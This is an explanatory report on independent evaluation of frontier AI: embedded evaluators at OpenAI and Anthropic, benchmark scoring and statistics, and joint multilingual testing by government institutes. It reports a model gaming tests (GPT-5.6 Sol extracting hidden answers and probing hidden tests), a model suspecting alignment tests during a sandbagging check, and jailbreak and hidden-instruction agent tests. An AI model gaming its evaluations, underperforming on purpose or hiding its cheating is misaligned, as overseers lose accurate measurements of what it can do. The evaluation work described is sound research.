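Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work for OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders shouldn't give it the same weight as an independent assessment.

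Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will examine four claims:

1. Training didn't reward models for subverting human control.
2. Demanding tests don't bring out such behavior.
3. Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will get relevant code, training data and records of training runs, and it can query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavorable.

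OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. The evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo also can't publish something just because an employee said it. If an engineer mentions that a team skipped a safety test, Apollo has to find independent proof or get OpenAI to formally confirm the statement (the agreement calls this an attestation). If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's faulty memory, but it also makes some findings depend on OpenAI's cooperation, since OpenAI decides which records Apollo can search.

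Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out different conditions. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can ask for more access, and will report which requests OpenAI refuses.

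Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of nonpublic information. The agreement also forbids Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. This is a serious limit, because examining unreleased models is one of the main reasons to embed evaluators. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to its OpenAI contact, then to executives and the committee, or go directly to the committee.

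### How the arrangements compare

| Design question | GovAI's recommendation | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | At least monitoring of agents, restrictions on agents, and alignment | The company's risks, incidents and practices | A separate, agreed topic for each assessor |
| Information gathering | Same access as staff doing similar work | Close to that of internal risk teams, with three excluded categories | Selected models and records; Apollo can talk only to approved staff |
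| Duration | Continuous | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Timing | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | Evaluators are already on site | One-off pilots; Transluce and OpenAI intend a longer follow-up in early 2027 |
| Terms of engagement | Agreed access, conflict-of-interest rules and legal protection | Binding agreements; the team keeps its work from other METR staff | Conflict-of-interest and cooling-off terms; OpenAI approves Transluce's team |
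| Disclosure | Detailed reports at least quarterly, with narrow redactions | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can criticize | Public reports with redactions; attestation for Apollo; nothing on internal-only models from Transluce |
| Escalation | A senior safety employee, then the board | No formal route reported | For Transluce, executives and the Safety and Security Committee |

Anthropic's arrangement follows the GovAI paper's recommendations on access, duration and freedom to publish more closely than OpenAI's agreement with Transluce does, but OpenAI's agreement has a clearer process for handling disputes. An evaluator negotiating with either company could reasonably ask for the better terms the other already accepts.

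Other developers' public commitments are weaker. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded evaluators. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing the White House accord, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a company can arrange the independent evaluation promised in the accord without letting evaluators into its offices.

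### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Critics quickly pointed out that OpenAI's agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce agrees and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

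OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, replied that the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also points out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord.

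These replies make a reasonable case for the agreements as a first step, but they don't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. An employee doesn't usually need permission to talk to a colleague. The planned follow-up with Transluce will be a good test of whether access deepens.

Von Arx also objected that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack. Slack messages can reveal doubts that never reach an official document, but they also contain personal information and unrelated business secrets. GovAI's researchers warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere if they know evaluators are reading. A sensible compromise would be to give evaluators access to the channels that safety teams use and let them request others, with a record of each refusal.

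Another objection, which applies even to METR's broad access at Anthropic, is that the team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, leaving some problems unreviewed, but he still thinks the arrangement is better than nothing. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

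A small team can be useful even though, as Krell rightly says, six people can't check everything. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. The inspectors can concentrate on the most important systems and sample the rest, and the possibility of a check gives staff a reason to be careful everywhere. Readers should take a report from such a team as evidence about what the team examined. It would help if each report listed the areas the team didn't have time to reach.

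The companies also choose their own evaluators. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine, or let it set different terms for each of them. Anthropic has responded to this problem by publishing what it looks for in an evaluator of advanced models: expertise, independence from the company, enough access, and freedom to publish. These criteria are good, but Anthropic still decides who meets them.

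OpenAI's approval of individual team members is easier to defend. Even international nuclear inspectors each need the host country's approval, partly to protect its industrial secrets. Approval becomes a problem if a company rejects people because they are likely to be critical. An evaluator could guard against this by publishing how many of its proposed staff the company rejected and why.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

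Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR. By his account, the company didn't specify what he had said and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the company actually fired him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

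Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned that the firings signaled to remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three urged OpenAI in a joint letter to keep working with outside evaluators, and wrote that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues.

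OpenAI gives a different account. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company first told the Wall Street Journal that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. On October 9 it added that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the employees' letter described. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it was still finalizing contracts with outside assessors. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private, as Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports.

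The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it can't easily disclose, and the employees may be right that it used a pretext. Either way, current employees now have reason to be cautious about talking to an outsider. OpenAI announced the promised agreements in November, but all three former employees regard them as a retreat from Altman's commitment.

A developer could reduce employees' fear of talking to evaluators by giving them written rules on what they may share and promising not to punish anyone who follows them. METR asked for private interviews with staff in a proposal published the day before Anthropic announced its arrangement. These would help because employees are less likely to admit a problem when a manager is listening. The written rules should also explain what happens after an honest mistake, since evaluators and engineers will often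 discuss details that nobody thought to classify in advance.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Large banks and AI developers both know more about their own risks than any outsider does, and their failures could hurt people who never did business with them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

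The main difference is that bank examiners have legal authority. In the United States, examiners of national banks can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Obstructing an examination is a crime. If examiners find unsafe practices, the regulator can order the bank to stop them, fine the bank, and remove its executives. The regulator chooses the examiners, and a bank can't turn them away for findings it dislikes.

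METR has none of these powers at Anthropic, and neither do the assessors at OpenAI. Their rights come from contracts the companies agreed to voluntarily. They can question employees but can't compel truthful answers. If they conclude that a model is too dangerous to use, they can warn the company and, within the limits of their agreement, the public, but they can't order the company to stop using it.

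Evaluators inside AI companies also can't give lawmakers information that a developer insists on keeping secret. In November 2026 METR published a report on AI research at Anthropic under a separate agreement, and a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company couldn't share the missing information because it might help other developers move faster, and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to verify. US banks can't withhold information from their examiners on such grounds.

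Embedded evaluators can share their opinions publicly, an advantage over bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential. METR, for example, can tell the public what it thinks of Anthropic. Publicity can put pressure on a company if customers, investors or politicians respond, but it is a weak substitute for the power to stop a dangerous practice immediately.

US law bars certain senior bank examiners for one year from taking paid work with a bank they supervised. An AI evaluator's cooling-off period depends on the contract, and the developer could agree to waive it.

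Contracts can make embedded evaluators' positions somewhat more secure, even without new laws. A developer could promise several months' notice before ending their access, except after a serious security breach, and let them publish the reason if their access ends. It could also commit to responding to urgent warnings by a deadline and let the evaluators tell a named government agency if it misses that deadline.

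## Agreeing how tests are run and scored

Two honest evaluators with the same access to the same model can still get different scores. Each has to decide how to word the prompts, which tools to give the model, how many attempts and how much computing power to allow, and what counts as a correct answer. The developer and the evaluator should agree on these choices before the test starts, because once they know the results, each may prefer whichever set-up produced the score it wanted.

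### How one model gets several scores

SWE-bench Verified is a well-known coding benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model gets a description of a problem and has to change the code so that it passes a set of tests. Developers have often quoted their scores when launching a model, but they haven't all run the benchmark in the same way. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, describes how they ran it. Its author also wrote OpenAI's explanation of why the benchmark had stopped being a useful measure of coding ability. A dash in the table means the post gives no detail.

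| Developer and model | Tasks run | Tools and reasoning | Runs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command line, file editor and planning tool | – |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | 500, apparently | Command line and file editor, apparently with reasoning off | 5 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | – | Reasoning on | 25 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | – | Maximum reasoning effort | 5 |
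| OpenAI, o3-mini | 477 | – | 4 |
| Google, Gemini 3 | 500, apparently | Command line, file tool and a tool for submitting answers | 10 |

The post's author thinks some of these changes have innocent causes. In the hectic weeks before a launch, for example, a company may plan ten runs, lose some to technical faults and report the average of five. But a reader can't tell whether this happened or the company picked the most flattering set-up. Independent evaluators make such changes too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page explains that Epoch uses the 484 tasks that work on its systems, and that it significantly upgraded its testing software in February 2026.

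Leaving out a few tasks can change the order of two closely matched models. If a model solves 80% of OpenAI's 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 76% to 81%, depending on how it would have done on the other 23.

The number of attempts can matter much more. Suppose a model solves a certain task 30% of the time, so its average score on that task is 30%. If the evaluator allows five attempts and gives credit when any of them succeeds, the model gets credit 83% of the time. If at least three must succeed, it gets credit only 16% of the time.

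Evaluators also set a token budget, which limits how much text the model can read and write during a test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI hacking test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at the highest budget, so UK AISI didn't find the limit of what the models could do.

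The software around the model, often called a harness or scaffold, gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after mistakes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness condensed earlier parts of the work to keep important details available. An evaluator using a simpler harness would have underestimated the model.

According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, bugs and instability at the providers that run the models are the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for new models. This makes it harder to test a model reliably in its first week, when people most want the results.

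Finally, evaluators can disagree about what counts as success. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that software project maintainers who reviewed AI-written code at METR's request would have rejected much of it, even though it had passed SWE-bench's tests. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because human programmers can usually revise their work after feedback, while the models had one attempt. Even when two evaluators agree on the score for each task, they may combine the scores differently. In one evaluation, NIST reported the average score across tasks on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, although the official score is calculated differently.

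### How big a difference has to be

Even with identical set-ups, some of the difference between two scores is due to chance. If a model solves 120 of 200 tasks, its success rate is 60%. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically falls from the true value by chance, is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 53% to 67%. This calculation assumes the tasks are a random sample of all the tasks the evaluator cares about.

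If another evaluator tests a second model on 200 different tasks and gets a similar score, both scores contain chance errors. The standard error of the difference is therefore larger than that of either score, at √2 × 3.5, or about 4.9 points. The scores have to differ by 1.96 × 4.9, or nearly 10 points, before the evaluators can tell the models apart at the 95% level. To detect a difference of 3 points this way, they would need about 2,050 tasks each. A reported lead of 2 points on a few hundred tasks may therefore be due to chance.

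Running both models on the same tasks helps a lot, because neither can get easier tasks by chance. Suppose model A solves 120 of the 200 tasks and model B solves 134, a difference of 7 points. B solves 20 tasks that A failed, A solves 6 that B failed, and they get the same result on the other 174. Only the 26 tasks where their results differ provide evidence about which model is better. The standard error of the difference is √((26/200 − 0.07²) ÷ 200), or about 2.5 points, so a lead of at least 4.9 points would be statistically significant. B's 7-point lead is large enough, but it wouldn't be if the models had done separate tasks.

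Testing two models on the same tasks reduces the error in comparing them because the same tasks tend to be difficult for different models. If one model's successes were unrelated to the other's, using the same tasks wouldn't reduce the error. Evaluators also need to publish their results for each task, because nobody can calculate the reduced error from the two totals alone.

Repeating the test also reduces chance errors, but how much it helps depends on what the evaluator wants to know. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a particular set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. If one-third of the variation in the 200-task example came from the model's inconsistency on the same task, and the rest from differences between tasks, running every task 25 times would cut the standard error for those 200 tasks from 2 points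 to 0.4. The standard error for similar tasks in general would fall only from 3.5 points to 2.9, because the evaluator would still have just 200 tasks. Anthropic's 25 runs for Opus 4.6 therefore made its SWE-bench score more precise, but did much less to reduce uncertainty about how the model would do on other code.

Repeated runs also show how consistent a model is. Princeton University researchers argue in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that evaluators should treat measuring consistency as a requirement. A model that always fails the same 30% of tasks is easier to use safely than one that fails a random 30% each time, because users can learn which tasks to leave to a human. The researchers ran 14 leading models five times on each task and found that reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily.

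### Instructions from the International Network, CAISI and OpenAI

Government institutes and developers have started to write common methods for testing AI. In July 2026 the International Network finished its first guide for third-party evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. It covers automated tests, in which software grades the answers, and mostly assumes that the evaluator is using an existing benchmark. The work goes roughly as follows:

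1. Write down why you are doing the evaluation and exactly which ability you want to measure.
2. Survey the available benchmarks. Read some of the questions, and check whether they are too easy or likely to have been in the training data.
3. Design the procedure. Always grade different models' answers in the same way. Use the same prompts if you want to compare models under equal conditions, but adapt them to each model if you want to see its best performance.
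4. Adjust the prompts and settings to bring out the model's abilities, which evaluators call elicitation. Use separate questions for this, and keep a record of everything you try.
5. Start with small trial runs. Save the full logs, including the model version, the provider and the settings.
6. Read transcripts to find bugs, refusals and cheating, and report the results with error bars.

Keeping separate questions for the final score is especially important, because an evaluator who tries 50 prompts on the same questions and reports the best result is partly reporting luck. The Network suggests using a handful of questions for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the final score.

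These percentages would work badly for a small benchmark. With 200 questions, they leave 40 to 60 for the final score, so a 60% success rate would have a standard error of 6 to 8 percentage points. The Network says that the split is a rule of thumb and that large benchmarks need a smaller share for tuning. An evaluator with few questions might do better to tune the set-up on a similar benchmark and save nearly all of its own questions for the final test.

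Many automated tests use a second AI model as the grader, because ordinary software can't check an essay the way it can check a sum. The Network recommends comparing the grader's decisions with human judgments on a representative sample. Evaluators should repeat the comparison when they change the grader, since otherwise they could mistake a stricter grader for a worse model.

CAISI released its guidance, NIST AI 800-2, as a draft on January 30, 2026, and accepted comments until March 31 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The Network's July guide still linked to this draft. CAISI's draft covers how to analyze and report results, which the Network's guide mostly leaves out. It advises evaluators to report uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark tested (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). CAISI also treats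 internet access as a particularly important choice, because a model with access can look up the answers.

OpenAI's playbook, from May 2026, starts from the claim that the evaluator wants to make:

- To find out what a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest set-up that a capable user might reasonably have.
- To compare models, the evaluator should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use the same harness or a standard set of harnesses.
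- To test safeguards, the evaluator should try the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could afford. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, its experts used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to build a harness that applied a jailbreak automatically throughout a conversation.

OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success, which is a good idea because a low success rate can be misleading. If an attack works 5% of the time and each attempt costs $20, a success costs about $400 on average, which many criminals could afford.

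OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models. Some of its advice goes against that interest, such as its advice to use strong elicitation, which tends to make a model look more dangerous. Its advice about Codex deserves more suspicion. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, and gives Codex as an example of a harness for comparing models from different companies. But a competitor's model may do worse in software that OpenAI designed. It would be fairer to run each model in a neutral harness and in its developer's harness, and publish both scores. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes something similar, with outside organizations running the tests.

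The Network, CAISI and OpenAI agree that evaluators should decide what they are measuring, describe the set-up and look for anything that could distort the score. Their agreement is not quite independent, because the Network built on CAISI's draft and both groups worked with industry. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the Network's early consensus as reflecting many of CAISI's efforts. Still, the advice is mostly ordinary good scientific practice, and an evaluator who ignores it should have to explain why. OpenAI's list of what to report doesn't mention error bars, but the other guides can fill that gap.

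The guides leave some choices to the evaluator. The Network and OpenAI tell evaluators to look for cheating, but neither sets a rule for scoring it. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists other unsettled questions, including how much detail to publish about dangerous capabilities and what to prioritize when money or time is short. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's institute has since suggested starting with the decision that the test will inform and asking which results would change it. An evaluator with one week could reasonably drop any test whose result wouldn't change the release decision.

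The biggest gap is in testing agents, which has produced many of the most important recent findings, including the Zero Energy result. The Network's guide leaves out tests of agents, safeguards and a model's tendency to misbehave, although much of its advice also applies to agents. The Network plans to work on agent tests next. OpenAI's playbook covers agents and safeguards but isn't meant to settle how to test for misaligned behavior. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft published in August, describes a framework for testing whole AI systems in the setting where people use them.

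### Shared software and benchmarks

Evaluators can avoid some differences in how they run and score tests by using the same software. UK AISI's Inspect is a free, open-source program that sends tasks to a model, runs its tools, grades its answers and records what happened. It comes with many public benchmarks, so a new evaluator doesn't have to start from scratch. Another team can also rerun the same code, which is much easier than reproducing a test from a written description.

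Changing software can affect the scores. When METR expanded its set of tasks and moved from its older program, Vivaria, to Inspect, it announced the change and retested models under the new set-up. Developers should have done the same each time they changed how they ran SWE-bench. Two evaluators who both use Inspect may still choose different prompts, budgets and graders, so using the same software isn't enough to make their results comparable.

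In 2022, Singapore's government introduced AI Verify, a testing framework and set of software tools for companies. It combines technical tests, such as whether a model treats groups of people differently, with questions about how the company manages its AI. The AI Verify Foundation, which includes companies from the AI industry, later added Project Moonshot for testing language models. Like Inspect, Moonshot comes with ready-made benchmarks. Singapore also publishes a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The kit is useful for a company that wants to check its customer service chatbot, for example, but doesn't need to measure the limits of the underlying model.

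MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, went further by agreeing on the test itself. Its AILuminate benchmark measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, hate, privacy violations and weapons capable of mass casualties. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, has about 24,000 prompts. Developers can practice on half of them, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for the official test. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025.

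A group of AI models grades the answers, and the system gets one of five marks from "poor" to "excellent". Most of the marks depend on how the system compares with a reference system. A "good" system gives roughly as many unsafe answers as the reference, while a "very good" one gives fewer than half as many. For "excellent", unsafe answers must make up less than 0.1% of the total, or fewer than 12 in 12,000. Identifying an "excellent" system requires a very accurate grader, because wrongly flagging 1% of safe answers would produce about 120 false alarms, enough to hide the difference between an excellent system and a much worse one.

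AILuminate is a good way to compare ordinary chatbots, because its hidden prompts make it harder for developers to train for the test. But its general grades cover single questions, so they are weak evidence of how a system would handle a long conversation or a determined attacker. Buyers should also check that the grades they compare come from the same version of the benchmark.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating problem

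In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the result depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same standard harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

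| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can reliably measure |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same test runs. OpenAI's playbook describes a smaller gap for GPT-5.4, whose time horizon fell from about 13 hours to 6 when METR excluded successes that came from cheating.

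Each method measures something slightly different. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer, who wants the model to do the work as instructed. But it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for skills it never demonstrated, although finding the loophole may be worrying in itself. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it most needed.

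METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it was right to publish them all. With more time, the best solution would be to close the loopholes and rerun those tasks. Evaluators should agree beforehand which method will provide the main result, because a developer that wants its model to look capable and one that wants it to look safe would prefer opposite choices.

METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and wasn't far ahead of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends partly on figures from the company whose model METR was evaluating.

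OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to review and approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that the reviewers would check only for confidential information, and says it didn't change its conclusions or tone in response to the review. METR could freely publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on nonpublic information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. There is no evidence that OpenAI abused this right, but the warning is still useful because readers would otherwise have no way to know the right existed.

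### Problems that a common procedure can't solve

Evaluators who use the same software, tasks and scoring can all get the same wrong answer. A test has validity if it measures what the evaluator wants to know, and agreement between evaluators doesn't guarantee this. Before its study with project maintainers, METR examined AI-written code for 18 real tasks. Its *Research Update* (2025) found that working code was often hard to use without changes because of missing tests, poor formatting or other quality problems. Automatic scoring that checked only whether the code worked would have missed these problems, however many evaluators repeated the test.

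*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language model benchmarks, recommends first defining the ability to be tested, then choosing representative tasks and analyzing the model's errors. Representative tasks are hard to choose for broad abilities such as reasoning, because nobody has a complete list of the tasks that require it. NIST still lists as an open research question how well tests before release predict a model's effects afterward.

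Test leakage can also mislead several evaluators at once. A model may have seen the answers in training, or it may find them during the test, online or in files left in the test environment. In software tasks, the project's version history may contain the correct solution.

Keeping questions secret is the most obvious remedy. NIST's new platform for testing models on private data began with models that handle both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Scale AI also kept the questions in its DualChem benchmark private, and FedScoop reports that the best models answered only about 67% of them correctly. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the questions. A good compromise is to publish some examples and let a few independent experts inspect the rest.

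A common procedure also doesn't stop a model from recognizing a test and changing its behavior. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by suggesting that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, so it didn't seem to be underperforming on purpose. However, Apollo found that 52% of its reasoning records showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in versions of the test without the threat.

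This result is reassuring about GPT-5.5's scores on those questions, but it doesn't show what the model would do in a test it treated as more important. The Network recommends reporting any awareness of being tested that appears in a model's reasoning, and warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it there. More realistic tests would help, but a more capable model may be better at spotting the remaining differences from real use.

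METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR may become more worried if a future model cheats much less, since that model could have learned to hide its cheating. A test before release can't rule this out, even if everyone agrees on how to score it.

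## Testing jointly across countries and languages

A safeguard that works in English may fail in Telugu, and an evaluator who speaks only English won't notice. Government institutes have therefore tried testing models together, so that each can contribute its languages and check the others' work. They mainly wanted to improve their methods, so the exercises are more useful for learning how to test across borders than for judging any model.

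### The International Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 and often meet alongside AI summits and research conferences. Members also test models outside the Network's exercises. For example, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes tests the two institutes ran jointly before OpenAI released o1 in December 2024.

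At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network's members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and made Britain the coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a shift from institutional safety frameworks toward rigorous, comparable measurement.

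The new name suggests a bigger change than there probably was, because the Network's exercises had been about measurement from the start. Its output has changed more, as it has since written guidance for third-party evaluators, but Adan and colleagues looked for joint exercises published up to October 2026 and found none after July 2025. Members also have national aims. In February 2026 NIST announced that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

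### The November 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. They knew that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy for the model, but they wanted to compare methods.

Singapore's team first scored a model at 89.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, while Britain's team scored it at 94.8% and the United States' team at 96.4%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. After sharing code and transcripts, they traced the gap to how their software extracted the model's answers and how long it let the model reason. Singapore might never have found the problem alone. Its corrected score was 96.2%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of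 Foundation Models*.

The teams' scores also differed on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and got a score of 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team had the model reason first, spent more time improving the prompt, and got 82.7. The teams had chosen different prompts on purpose to see how much they mattered. Institutes that want comparable results have to agree on how much effort to put into prompting, or publish the full range of scores.

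The American institute also ran a knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute gave the model worked examples in English for every language, which may explain part of the gap. The members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

### Ten languages in February 2025

Singapore and Japan led a larger exercise on whether safeguards work in languages other than English. It tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with about 700 prompts on violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The ten languages were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, though Cantonese and some others were tested with only some of the prompts. Singapore ran all the tests and had an AI model grade the answers. People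 who knew each language then graded them again.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders found one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Answers in other languages were generally slightly less safe than those in English. Jailbreaks were the biggest weakness, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

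The AI grader disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Errors that large could hide the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to find, or create false ones. The most common problem was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also gave practical advice. The AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it.

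Translation caused other problems. Machine translation into Cantonese kept producing Mandarin, so a native speaker had to edit it heavily. Even a well-translated prompt can be a bad test if the law or culture is different. Canada's reviewers found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright violations, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

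The reported results come from one run in each language, and most languages had few reviewers. Since different people graded each language, a strict reviewer could make a model look less safe in that language. Vij and colleagues found that more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers, but some of the smaller gaps could still be due to the reviewers.

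Britain led a separate set of hacking tests on Mistral Large. It ran two benchmarks ten times each: Cybench, which has 40 tasks, and a French benchmark with 13,000 prompts. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. This time the members agreed on prompts beforehand and all used Britain's Inspect software, which saved them time when they compared results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no success rates by language, so readers can't tell whether the model hacked better in English.

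### AI agents in July 2025

Every member except the United States took part in the third exercise, which tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The exercise added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. Some tasks were requests to commit fraud. Others hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page that the agent had to read. Others were innocent requests with a trap, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password.

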